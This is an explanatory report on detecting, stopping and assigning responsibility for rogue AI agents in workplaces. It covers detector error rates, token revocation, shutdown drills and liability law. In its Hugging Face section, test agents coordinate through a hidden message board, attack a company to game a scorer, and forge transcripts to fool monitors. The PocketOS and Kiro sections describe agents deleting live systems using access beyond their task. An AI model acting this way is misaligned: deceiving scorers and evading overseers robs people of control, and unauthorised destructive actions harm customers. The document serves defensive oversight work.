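Tuan and Sanyal mention AgentAuditor, a system for judging whether agents behaved safely, which reached "human-level accuracy" on 2,293 records covering 15 types of risk. This is encouraging evidence that a language model can assess such records, but accuracy is a poor measure when harm is rare. If one session in 10,000 is harmful, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate.

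Microsoft's description of how Defender monitors and blocks Copilot Studio agents gives no detection or false-alarm rate, so a customer can't use it to estimate how many reviewers to hire. Microsoft also says that an agent can't change its own logic unless someone republishes the agent. This blocks one route to rogue behaviour, but Snyk's Indexer went wrong without any change to its settings.

An organisation can measure a detector's false alarm rate fairly easily by running it silently on its own agents and having people examine whatever it flags. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,500, it needs about 31,500 harmless sessions without a false alarm. The Pentagon's agents would produce that many sessions in little more than a day.

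Measuring detection is harder because real harmful sessions are scarce and nobody knows how many went unnoticed, so the organisation has to plant some. If it plants 18 and the detector catches 17, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 73% to nearly 100%, so it needs to plant hundreds for a precise estimate. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of harm that somebody thought to plant.

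### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's premises investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

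OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of these agents to test their hacking skills. One of the models was an internal one that OpenAI called highly persistent, and some of the agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how likely an employee's invoice agent is to do anything similar, but much better evidence about what a monitor can miss when it examines agents one at a time.

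OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but the agents found that they could exchange messages through a shared system for installing software. Within hours, more than 50 were using it as a message board. About 1,200 eventually took part, posting over 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days. About 700 joined the attack. According to METR, they seemed to want information about how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could get passing marks on tasks they couldn't complete.

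One coordinating agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and other agents passed its assignments on. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work that could be traced to that coordinator. A monitor reading the record of one of those nine agents would see a narrow technical job but not the plan that explained it, which was in other agents' records.

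Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would give the others useful information. In one agent's record, such a run could easily look like an ordinary crash. Overseers would have a better chance of spotting the connection if they counted crashes across the whole population and checked which agents had exchanged messages beforehand.

Comparing agents with their peers could have been misleading. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. A detector that used this group as its baseline would have treated attacking as normal and flagged the few agents that stayed out.

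The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they developed a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. All the cases it noticed were small tests, but larger ones might have been harder to see. To detect a convincing substitution, a monitor has to compare the transcript with a log from a system the agent doesn't control.

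Even so, a language model monitoring each agent's reasoning might have flagged hundreds of them. Many agents wrote about deceiving the scorer, some described the attack as outside their assigned task, and they showed little interest in disguising this reasoning. But the alarms would have been separate, with nothing to show that the agents were part of one operation. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so its findings don't establish which monitors were running or what they caught.

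METR's search is a rare example of language-model detectors being used on real rogue agents. There was too much text for three people to read. At ten seconds each, the messages alone would have taken one person 194 hours. The investigators therefore relied on AI classifiers, mostly running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They say the AI agents that did much of the analysis were often unreliable. The search for altered transcripts missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. METR gives no overall detection or false-alarm rate because nobody had a complete list of altered transcripts to check the results against.

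The results also depended on the wording of the question. A strict search found that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches with looser criteria, which also counted some other kinds of interference with the scorer, found around 50%. The results of an office monitor that asks whether an agent "exceeded its purpose" would probably depend just as much on how its designers define that purpose.

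METR estimates that these analyses used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. That is about $300 for each of the 1,300 transcripts, although the total also covers the message board and repeated experiments. Office sessions are much shorter and would cost far less to read, but no organisation could afford to examine every session this thoroughly.

A much simpler check might have exposed the message board within hours. The agents were supposed to be isolated, so any sign that one agent had read what another wrote should have raised an alarm, whatever the message contained. In an office, the same rule would cause constant false alarms, because agents legitimately share folders, mailboxes and ticket systems. An office monitor could instead look for a sudden rise in the number of agents writing to the same new place, and ask a person to check what they are writing.

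## Stopping an agent and repairing the damage

Once a reviewer confirms that an alarm is real, somebody has to stop the agent and undo what it did. Suppose the invoice agent has started emailing one supplier's bank details to another. An administrator could delete the agent, but the firm would lose the settings that might explain the fault, and nobody would be entering invoices. If she only held its outgoing emails, the leak would stop and the agent could keep entering invoices.

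### Seven responses, from mild to severe

The table describes a typical no-code builder, though products differ.

| Response | Who can usually order it | When it takes effect | What happens to the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one action | A rule or monitor, automatically | Before the action | Everything remains, including the blocked request |
| Require approval | The owner or an administrator | At the next action of that kind | Everything remains, and each decision adds a record |
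| Slow the agent | An administrator | At the next action | Everything remains |
| Remove a connector | The owner or an administrator | Often at the next session | The old setting is lost unless the builder keeps past versions |
| Revoke access | An identity administrator, sometimes the owner | Within seconds, or after more than an hour | Settings and logs remain |
| Quarantine | An administrator | At the next attempt to use the agent | Settings and logs remain |
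| Delete | An administrator or the owner | Within minutes to a day | Settings and files may be gone for good |

The milder responses reduce the damage an agent can do while a reviewer investigates. If the invoice agent sends one email a minute and the investigation takes two hours, 120 emails go out in that time. Limiting the agent to one email every ten minutes cuts that to 12.

Quarantine means suspending an agent while keeping its settings and logs for investigation. In Copilot Studio, according to Microsoft, makers and users can still see a quarantined agent but can't use it. Only three kinds of senior administrator can quarantine an agent. More people can disable an agent's identity, which stops it from signing in. Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), an automated summary of changes to Microsoft's documentation, reports that an agent's sponsor can disable it but can't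 enable it again. Compass Security found in its tests that sponsors had less power than this. Letting sponsors disable agents suits an emergency, because the person who knows the agent can stop it quickly and a second person has to agree before it restarts.

Whoever orders an agent stopped should then try to use it, because a command can appear to work and do nothing. In February 2026, Microsoft warned in its instructions that quarantining an older type of chatbot returned a success message although the chatbot stayed available. By May, Microsoft had replaced that message with an error. A block can also be partial. Microsoft says that when an administrator uses the Microsoft 365 admin centre to block an agent built in SharePoint or Foundry, the agent becomes unavailable only in Copilot Chat, so people may still reach it elsewhere.

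Deletion should be the last step. Deleting an agent made with Microsoft's simplest builder also destroys its files, and nobody can reverse it. An investigator could then read the agent's instructions only if somebody had already copied them.

### Why a disabled agent can keep working

The system that receives an access token can check the token's signature and expiry time without contacting the identity system that issued it. This keeps calls fast, but it means disabling an agent only stops it from getting new tokens, and any token the agent already holds keeps working until it expires.

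Suppose an administrator disables the invoice agent when its token has 60 minutes left, and the agent makes 10 calls a minute. It can still make up to

$$10 \text{ calls per minute} \times 60 \text{ minutes} = 600 \text{ calls}$$

If each call can return 50 suppliers' records, that is enough to copy the whole database of 20,000 suppliers after the administrator believes she has stopped the agent. The number falls if the receiving system learns of the change sooner:

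| How the receiving system learns that the agent is disabled | Further calls |
|---|---|
| It doesn't, so the token works until it expires | Up to 600 |
| The identity system notifies it within 15 minutes | Up to 150 |
| It asks the identity system about every call | None, except perhaps one already in progress |

Checking every call with the identity system is feasible, since even if all 7.2 million weekly events estimated earlier for the Pentagon were such calls, they would average only 12 a second. But every agent would stop whenever the identity system failed. Another option is a shorter token. A five-minute token limits the agent to 50 further calls, but the agent has to renew it 12 times an hour. Microsoft's tokens last 60 to 90 minutes by default, and Microsoft describes the choice as a trade-off between performance and how long a disabled account keeps its access.

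Microsoft also has a notification system, called continuous access evaluation. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that the identity system and the receiving services exchange notices of security changes directly, so a service can refuse a token that is formally still valid. Microsoft says this can take up to 15 minutes.

Continuous access evaluation covers software accounts much more narrowly than it covers people. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* limits it to requests sent to Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft 365 data, and the program's developer has to opt in. It wouldn't help with an invoice agent's requests to read a ledger from another supplier. An undated independent test, michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals*, found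 that even deleting a program's identity didn't stop its existing token from working with Graph. Microsoft may have fixed this since. Microsoft added Power Platform, which includes Copilot Studio, in August 2026, but a month later Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) still found the overall picture "considerably less rosy" than Microsoft's version.

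Cancelling the token may not end the work either. The builder's scheduler can start a new session at midnight, using a connection the maker stored months ago. A colleague may have copied the agent, and the copy has its own identity and the same fault. The agent may have passed tasks to other agents, which carry on under their own accounts. The mail system may also have 300 of the agent's messages waiting to be sent.

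The administrator therefore has to turn off the schedule, disable the identity, revoke the tokens and empty the outgoing mail queue. She can then search the audit records for the session's identifier to find any agents that took over part of the work. Finally, she should watch the logs of the mail system and the ledger for an hour or two to catch activity from any route she missed.

Agents on other companies' platforms need separate action. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Choose an ecosystem partner for agent security and governance* said that administrators would "soon" be able to start, stop and delete agents in Amazon's and Google's clouds from Microsoft's registry. Until then, administrators could see an agent listed there without being able to stop it. If the invoice agent has sent a request to a supplier's own agent, the firm can only ask the supplier to stop that agent. Reid and colleagues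 advise organisations to work out in advance where their "unilateral reach" ends.

### When to stop an agent automatically

A monitor can disable an agent in seconds, while a person may take hours to look at the alarm, especially at night. But most alarms are false, and stopping a harmless agent costs money. If 2,000 employees each lose six minutes of work for every hour an agent is down, and their time is worth $50 an hour, the outage costs $10,000 an hour.

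Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *H* the hourly harm from a rogue agent and *C* the hourly cost of an outage. Leaving the agent running until somebody checks costs *pH* an hour on average, and stopping it wrongly costs (1 − *p*)*C*. Automatic shutdown is therefore worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

Suppose a rogue agent would do $5,000 of harm an hour. All the costs in this table are assumptions.

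| Agent and response | Cost of stopping, per hour | Stop automatically if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| HR assistant's agent: switch it off | $50 | 1% |
| Popular agent at night: switch it off | $200 | 4% |
| Popular agent by day: hold its emails only | $500 | 9% |
| Popular agent by day: switch it off | $10,000 | 67% |

In the earlier example, under 1% of first-stage alarms were real, but 15% of those that passed a reasonably good second check were. With a 15% chance that the alarm is real, the monitor could switch off the HR assistant's agent at any hour and the popular agent at night. During the day, it could hold the popular agent's emails, if the emails were causing the harm, and let a person decide whether to shut the agent down completely. A single threshold for all agents would either interrupt thousands of people needlessly or leave risky small agents running until morning.

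The length of the delay doesn't appear in the formula because it multiplies both costs equally. A faster review reduces both, so an on-call reviewer is valuable whatever the threshold is. The formula assumes that harm builds up steadily, but a leak like the payroll agent's is complete within seconds, so the monitor has to hold that kind of action before it runs.

Microsoft's identity system can block an agent automatically when the agent's risk level reaches "high". But the six kinds of suspicious behaviour it looks for are detected "offline", Microsoft's term for detections that come some time after the event. Blocking was also the only control Microsoft listed for agents under risk-based policies, because an agent can't answer a prompt for extra proof of identity as a person can. Milder responses have to come from the agent builder or the connectors.

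After a false alarm, an administrator can dismiss the risk and enable the agent again. If an attacker has taken over the agent, Microsoft advises replacing its credentials before enabling it again, since otherwise the attacker can sign back in.

### One fault in many agents

Suppose the 200 copies of the expense-checking agent share a blueprint, and a mistaken edit to it lets them all approve claims. Disabling them one by one, at a minute each, would take over three hours. Disabling the blueprint stops all of them with one command and prevents anyone from making more.

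Whether to disable a blueprint depends on where the fault is. If one department changed its own copy's instructions, disabling the blueprint would also stop 199 sound agents. If the fault is in the blueprint's permissions or credentials, stopping one copy achieves very little. An attacker who adds a credential to a blueprint can reach its agents in other organisations, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent Id* (2026). If the fault is in a connector that 3,000 agents use, removing the connector leaves their other functions working.

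Deleting a blueprint is much harder to undo. It also deletes the identities made from the blueprint, though Microsoft says this can happen hours or days later. Administrators have 30 days to restore the identities, but must do so one at a time once they have been deleted. At two minutes each, restoring 200 would take nearly seven hours.

If a fault could affect every agent, administrators can block all agents in the organisation from getting tokens. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes three separate policies for this, covering agents' own identities, the person-like accounts that some agents have, and users who sign in to agents. If an administrator sets only the first, agents can still get tokens in the other two ways. Agents from older versions of Copilot Studio may have none of these identities, so the policies can miss them. According to *Agent Id*, the identity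 system applies such policies when an agent requests a token, so tokens already issued can still work after the block.

Microsoft warns that the block may cause existing agents to fail, stop some Microsoft products from working properly, and lead to more helpdesk calls about features that "fail quietly". If the block lasts, teams may also start building agents under ordinary software accounts, which are harder to recognise. Microsoft recommends running the policies in report-only mode first, which records what they would have blocked. Administrators have to do this before an emergency, because nobody will want to wait for a trial while agents are approving false claims. After stopping the agents, administrators can test the repair on five copies, watch them for a day, and then restart the rest.

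### A database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, a programming agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident about a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system. When a credential didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. To do that, it searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to his entire account at Railway, the company that hosted the data. Railway's programming interface accepted the request without requiring confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and appeared to erase the volume's backups too.

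The most recent backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

Railway did recover it. Abdelwahab wrote for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that deletions made through its website were delayed for 48 hours, during which customers could cancel them, but deletions made through the programming interface took effect at once. Railway then added the same delay to the interface and to the deletion of backups.

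The two men disagree about some of the causes. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular tasks, while Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed but the website didn't make the choice clear. Crane was an angry customer who had contacted lawyers, and Abdelwahab was defending his employer. They agree that the token gave too much access and that the deletion was immediate.

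Crane also published what he called the agent's confession, in which it listed the safety rules it had broken. An explanation that a model writes after the event is weak evidence of why it acted, but this one suggests that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands when it ran one.

None of the seven responses would have worked after the fact. No reviewer could have read an alarm in nine seconds. Disabling the agent's own account would not have cancelled the token, which belonged to Crane's account. A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, and a delay at Railway would have made it harmless. An employee's no-code agent is less likely to search a computer for tokens, but the same could happen if its maker pasted a powerful key into its instructions.

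### Which actions can be reversed

Railway's 48-hour delay is a soft delete, which hides data for a period before erasing it. Soft deletes work for files and databases, but agents also take actions that can't be undone.

| Action | How to reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Draft an email | Delete the draft | Nothing |
| Delete a file | Restore it from the recycle bin or a backup | Changes made since the backup are lost |
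| Change a supplier's account number | Put the old number back | Payments already sent to the wrong account |
| Pay an invoice twice | Ask the supplier for a refund | The supplier may refuse or be slow |
| Email bank details to the wrong supplier | Send a correction and ask for deletion | The supplier has seen them |
| Show a supervisor his colleagues' salaries | None | He knows them |

A refund request is a compensating action, a new action that offsets an earlier one instead of erasing it. Software can store a compensating action for each step the agent takes. To repair the damage, it should run these actions in reverse order, because later steps often depend on earlier ones.

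Even a simple reversal can do new damage if someone has changed the record since. Suppose the agent changes a supplier's account number from A to B on Monday, and an accountant notices the error on Tuesday and enters the supplier's new number, C. Restoring A on Wednesday would make the record wrong again. The software should restore A only if the record still contains B, and otherwise ask a person.

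Backups work much better for sudden losses than for slow damage. If a firm backs up its ledger every night and the ledger is deleted at a random moment, the firm loses 12 hours of changes on average and 24 at most. But if the invoice agent has been altering one entry in a hundred for three weeks, the last clean backup is three weeks old, and restoring it would discard all the genuine work since. The firm would do better to repair only the entries the agent changed, which requires an audit log with the old value of each. It also helps to keep backups where the agent can't access them.

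Staging changes prevents damage instead of repairing it. Railway's version collects proposed changes in a list, shows the user how each would alter the system, and waits for her to apply them. An accountant overseeing an invoice agent could review one list of 60 proposed ledger entries at four o'clock instead of answering 60 separate requests. Long lists can still cause approval fatigue.

### The disputed outage at Amazon

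The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, attributed a 13-hour outage in December 2025 to Kiro, Amazon's programming agent. According to The Decoder's summary, engineers let Kiro make some changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a system that customers used. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* added that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but in this case was working with an engineer who had broader permissions.

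Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer enquiries about it. Amazon argued that the same fault could have occurred with any tool or with a manual change. It has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

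These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, because an agent can choose a bad action and also have permissions it should never have had. In its statement, Amazon calls the interruption brief without saying how long it lasted, and doesn't deny that Kiro chose to delete the environment. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to emphasise the permissions, while outsiders can't check the newspaper's anonymous sources. Amazon's remedy is sensible on either account, since a second reviewer might have stopped the deletion whether a person or an agent proposed it.

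The accounts contradict each other about a second outage. Several employees told the newspaper that another Amazon tool, Q Developer, had been involved in it, and a senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected its cloud business "entirely false", and the public evidence doesn't show who is right.

Neither account mentions lost data. Losing an environment is reversible in principle if engineers can rebuild it from saved instructions, but the service is down until they finish. A firm that classes an action as reversible should therefore record how long the reversal takes.

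### Practising a shutdown

An administrator can run a drill to check that an agent's "disable" button works, rather than assume it does. She could set up a harmless agent that writes the time to a file once a minute, give it a nightly schedule, and have it start a second agent that does the same. Then she would ask the staff on duty to stop it, without telling them how it was built, and count the entries that appear after they report success.

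If 75 entries appear and then stop, an old token probably kept working until it expired. If entries resume at midnight, the staff missed the schedule. If they never stop, the staff probably missed the second agent. The firm should repeat the drill for each platform and each kind of access, and hold at least one at a weekend, because its customers may be working then, as PocketOS's were when they were handing over cars on a Saturday.

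## Who answers for an agent

Shutting an agent down doesn't withdraw what it has already promised. Suppose a returns clerk at a furniture retailer builds an agent that reads a customer's message, looks up the order and the refund policy, and emails a reply. A colleague in customer service runs it on a message from a woman who wants to return a $900 sofa after 45 days, which is past the retailer's 30-day limit. But somebody in marketing has saved last winter's 60-day holiday policy in the folder the agent searches, so the agent offers her a full refund. She hires a van for $80 and brings the sofa back.

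The retailer now has to work out who should have been looking after the agent, who must explain the offer, and who pays. People call all three "responsible", which causes confusion because they are usually different people.

| | Looking after the agent | Explaining the offer | Paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker (the clerk) | Until she hands it over | What she built it to do, and why she chose that folder | Normally nothing |
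| Owner (at first also the clerk) | Keeps the instructions and folder correct, and acts on warnings | Leads the explanation | Normally nothing |
| User (the colleague) | Reports odd replies | What he asked, and whether he read the reply | Normally nothing |
| Administrator | Sets limits on the builder, and can stop the agent | Supplies the logs | Normally nothing |
| Employer (the retailer) | Provides rules, training and staff time | Answers to the customer and any regulator | The customer's refund or losses |
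| Supplier of the builder | Keeps the builder working as described | Whether the builder or model changed | Only what its contract or the law requires |

The last column gives the usual position, though details vary by country. Employers are generally liable to outsiders for what their staff do at work, and can rarely recover the cost of an honest mistake from the employee who made it. Suppliers often cap their liability by contract.

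Reid and colleagues recommend that someone be answerable for each agent's actions, for the business process it carries out, and for the guardrails that constrain it. The clerk can answer for the process because she knows the refund rules, but not for guardrails that an administrator controls, such as whether the mail connector may send without approval. A registry with a single "owner" field doesn't separate these responsibilities, but adding a second field for the person in charge of the guardrails would take little work.

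Finding the cause is harder than filling in the table. Marketing saved the old policy, the clerk chose a folder that other people could edit, the colleague didn't check the reply, and nobody had limited the offers the agent could make. Changing any one of these would probably have prevented the mistake, so a useful explanation covers all four.

### Microsoft's ownership rules

Microsoft generally requires every agent to have two owners, at least one of them a full-time employee. Powers and colleagues list how Microsoft's IT department varies this rule by type of agent. Some of the rules were still only planned in April 2026.

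| Type of agent | Must it have an owner? | What happens over time |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest builder, no files or actions | No | Microsoft deletes it if it has no owner (method undecided) |
| Simplest builder, with embedded content | Yes; Microsoft asks for a second when the maker shares it | Microsoft deletes it if it has no owner |
| Copilot Studio, personal workspace | Yes | Microsoft deletes the workspace when the owner leaves |
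| Copilot Studio, shared workspace | Yes | Somebody must confirm the workspace, which must meet the rules |
| SharePoint | Yes | Somebody must confirm the site, which must meet the rules |
| Belonging to a Microsoft 365 group | Yes | The agent lasts as long as the group |

The simplest agents are exempt because, in Microsoft's view, taking one over carries little risk. Asking for a second owner when an agent is shared is sensible, since that is when other people start to depend on it. The two-owner rule fits personal workspaces less well, because each has a single owner by design.

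The benefit of a second owner depends on how quickly the organisation replaces one who leaves. Suppose 15% of staff leave each year. Of 100,000 agents with one owner each, 15,000 would lose that owner within a year. With two owners who leave independently, and no replacements, both would be gone for 0.15² of the agents, or 2,250. If the organisation replaces each departing owner within 30 days, the share that is ever without an owner falls to roughly

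$$2 \times 0.15 \times 0.15 \times \frac{30}{365} \approx 0.37\%$$

or about 370 agents. But nearly 28,000 agents would lose at least one owner during the year, so somebody would have to find and brief more than 500 new owners a week. The calculation also assumes that owners leave independently. When a company closes a department, both may leave on the same day.

Periodic confirmation of ownership, which Microsoft calls attestation, catches owners who have changed jobs but not left the company. If the organisation asks once a year, such a change goes unnoticed for six months on average. At three minutes per agent, confirming 100,000 agents takes 5,000 hours a year if done annually and 20,000 if done quarterly. Microsoft reduces the work by having people confirm a whole workspace or site, but one click can then cover twenty agents that nobody has looked at. Owners may also confirm out of habit,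 as people do with permission requests, so the form should ask something they have to look up, such as who used the agent last month.

### After the maker resigns

Suppose the returns clerk gives a month's notice. If she built her agent in a personal workspace, Microsoft's rule would delete the workspace when she left. Microsoft treats an individual's agents like that person's other apps. This prevents an agent from running for years with nobody in charge, but her colleagues may find that the tool they use to answer customers has gone.

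In a shared workspace, the second owner takes over. Besides putting a new name in the registry, he should check whether any connector still uses the clerk's sign-in, read the instructions, see who can edit the folder, and test the agent on a few old cases. If he does this while the clerk is still there, he can ask her why the instructions mention garden furniture. He also needs to find a new second owner.

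Microsoft planned automated workflows to notify managers and co-sponsors when an agent's owner leaves. The plan, described in slides, covered agents that have accounts like a person's, with a mailbox and file storage. Employees can "hire" such an agent from a store. The agent then reports to a "hiring manager", who can limit whom it deals with.

If nobody will take over the refund agent, the retailer should quarantine it before deleting it. The sofa customer might complain six weeks after the clerk leaves, when both the clerk and the agent are gone. The retailer should therefore keep a copy of the agent's instructions, settings and change history for as long as it keeps the logs, and ask the departing owner for a short handover note.

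Work that the agent has already started can raise the same problem. The Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research with a companion report on managing agents, points out that agents can keep running after the session in which a user authorised them has ended (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). It advises organisations to decide in advance whether an agent's credentials then expire, pass to somebody else or need fresh approval.

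### How administrators divide the work

Microsoft began with five administrators who managed AI alongside their other jobs and met once a week. One ran Teams, two ran the Power Platform, one ran the employee-experience product Viva, and one had broad authority over the whole tenant. Powers and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement left out the people who manage agents' identities, data protection, threat detection, mailboxes, files and laptops. The revised team includes two full-time AI administrators.

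An identity administrator can disable the refund agent's account, a mail administrator can hold unsent messages, a file administrator can find out who saved the old policy, and a security analyst can check whether the customer's message contained hidden instructions. The AI administrator can block the agent but may not be able to do any of these things. If each person waits for another to begin, the agent goes on making offers, so the retailer needs to name one person to lead the response before anything goes wrong.

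By August, according to Redmond Channel Partner, Microsoft was developing an oversight model with three groups: AI administrators, agent identity administrators, and teams for security, compliance and governance. Microsoft's registry gives all three groups the same information about each agent.

None of these groups could look after each agent separately. The two full-time administrators would need about two years to spend one minute on each of Microsoft's 500,000 apps and agents. Owners therefore have to handle the day-to-day care, and most of them have another job and little technical training.

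### What a maker can be expected to foresee

It seems unfair to hold the clerk responsible for behaviour she couldn't have predicted. She never told the agent to offer 60 days, and it may have answered correctly every time she tried it. The model might also read the same two policies differently tomorrow.

However, she could take precautions without predicting this particular offer, because anyone who lets software send refund offers can foresee that some will be wrong. She could set the agent to draft replies instead of sending them, or keep the policy in a folder that only she can edit. In many countries, negligence law similarly depends on whether a reasonable person would have foreseen that kind of harm.

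That argument works only for risks she had a fair chance to learn about. She could be expected to notice two conflicting policies in a folder she chose, but hardly to know that the supplier had replaced the model overnight or that a customer's email could contain instructions the agent might follow. If the retailer gave her the builder with a ten-minute video that mentioned neither risk, the retailer is mostly to blame for the failure to foresee them. If she dismissed a warning in the builder that other people could edit the folder, she bears more of the blame, though less than it seems if she sees thirty such warnings a week.

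A person can also have a duty to put something right without being to blame for it. Reid and colleagues compare the responsible party to a leader who answers for her team. The comparison supports giving every agent an owner, but it overstates the owner's control. A team leader can question her staff, learn their habits and usually take work away from them. An owner who can't read the agent's logs or switch it off has no means of carrying out the duty, much like the sponsors in Compass Security's tests. An organisation shouldn't record anyone as an owner until it has given that person a working off switch and someone to call.

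### Maker, employer or supplier

The best argument for holding makers responsible for their agents is that the clerk who built the agent knows what it is for. She chose its folder and audience, and she can correct an outdated policy in a minute. She has less reason to do so if she knows that nobody will ever ask her about it, and administrators who have never handled a return are unlikely to spot the mistake for her.

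Making her pay would be a poor way to encourage care. A $900 refund is 18 hours' wages at $50 an hour. She might stop building agents, or build them where her employer can't see them. She would also have a reason to delete the evidence after a mistake. Colleagues would refuse to become second owners.

The employer is better able to bear the cost than the employee who made the agent. It chose the builder, set the rules and gains from the time saved. It can also spread occasional losses over thousands of agents or insure against them. The case is stronger when managers push staff to build agents, as some Pentagon leaders reportedly did, because they can't then reasonably treat the results as the makers' private projects.

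It also matters who can prevent the harm most cheaply. In an invented example, a large company has 5,000 agents that write to customers, and each makes $400 of wrong offers a year, or $2 million in all.

| Precaution | Cost | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Every maker spends four more hours testing | $1 million | $500,000 |
| The builder holds any offer outside set limits for a person to check | $150,000 | $1 million |
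| Each maker removes outdated policies from the folder | $10,000 | $300,000 |

Extra testing costs more than it saves. The second precaution is worth its cost, but makers can't install it, and charging them for mistakes wouldn't lead anyone else to install it. The third is the cheapest, and only people who know the policies can carry it out. Responsibility for each precaution should therefore go to whoever can take it.

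Only the supplier can take some precautions, such as setting safer defaults for every customer at once. But the supplier can't know that a sofa must be returned within 30 days. Bengio and colleagues divide the duties among developers of models, developers of agents, the organisations that deploy them and cloud platforms, and conclude that none of these can make agents reliable and secure alone. Their scheme has no separate category for makers who can't program. The supplier of a no-code builder does much of what they expect of an agent developer, while the clerk's choices fall under the duties they assign to the deployer, in this case her employer.

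It seems right that the employer should pay the customer and answer to outsiders, then recover the money from the supplier if the builder didn't work as described. The clerk owes her employer ordinary care and an honest account. Disciplining her makes sense if she ignored a clear warning or hid a failure, but a manager who punishes her for reporting a wrong offer will probably hear about fewer of them.

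### The Air Canada ruling

The best-known ruling on this kind of mistake, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, also concerned a refund. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided the case in February 2024. Jake Moffatt had consulted the airline's chatbot after his grandmother died, and it told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The answer linked to a page that said the airline didn't give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused his claim.

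Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether on a page or from a chatbot, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

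In the sofa case, this reasoning would make the retailer responsible for its agent's email, as it would be for a clerk's letter. The customer relied on the offer when she hired the van. Her claim would be weaker if she had known about the 30-day limit, or if the offer had been absurd, such as $90,000 for a $900 sofa.

The ruling has limited reach because the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, the sum was small, and Air Canada offered little evidence about how the chatbot worked. The tribunal decided only the customer's dispute with the airline, so it didn't consider whether the airline could recover the money from a supplier or what the airline could ask of the employee who set up the chatbot.

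### The EU's rules and Singapore's guidance

The European Union's AI Act attaches its heaviest duties to high-risk systems, which it defines mainly by their purpose. An organisation that uses such a system, called a deployer, must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must also keep any automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

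These duties fall on the organisation, so the clerk doesn't become a deployer by building an agent at work. Providers of high-risk systems have their own duties. Bengio and colleagues quote the requirement that such systems be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately".

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

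Most ordinary office agents fall outside the high-risk rules. The classifications below are an interpretation, because regulators and courts have not yet decided cases like these.

| Agent | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | No | The Act doesn't list refunds |
| Invoice agent | No | The Act doesn't list bookkeeping |
| Payroll agent that answers questions about pay dates | No | It makes no decision about workers |
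| Action-list agent | No | It records tasks that people agreed in a meeting |
| The same agent, told to rank the team by missed deadlines | Yes | It evaluates workers' performance |
| HR agent that arranges interviews | No | It performs a narrow procedural task |
| The same agent, told to rank applicants | Yes | It evaluates candidates for a job |

The analyst could therefore move her action-list agent into the high-risk category by adding one sentence to its instructions. Her employer might then become the agent's provider and take on heavier duties, because the Act can treat an organisation that changes a system's purpose in this way as a provider. An employer that deletes logs after 30 days would also break the six-month rule, once the rule applies. Any automatic check that re-sorts edited agents by risk should cover their instructions as well as their permissions.

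Data-protection and consumer law still apply to agents outside the high-risk category. The payroll agent that disclosed salaries, for example, could get the employer using it into serious legal trouble even if it isn't in that category.

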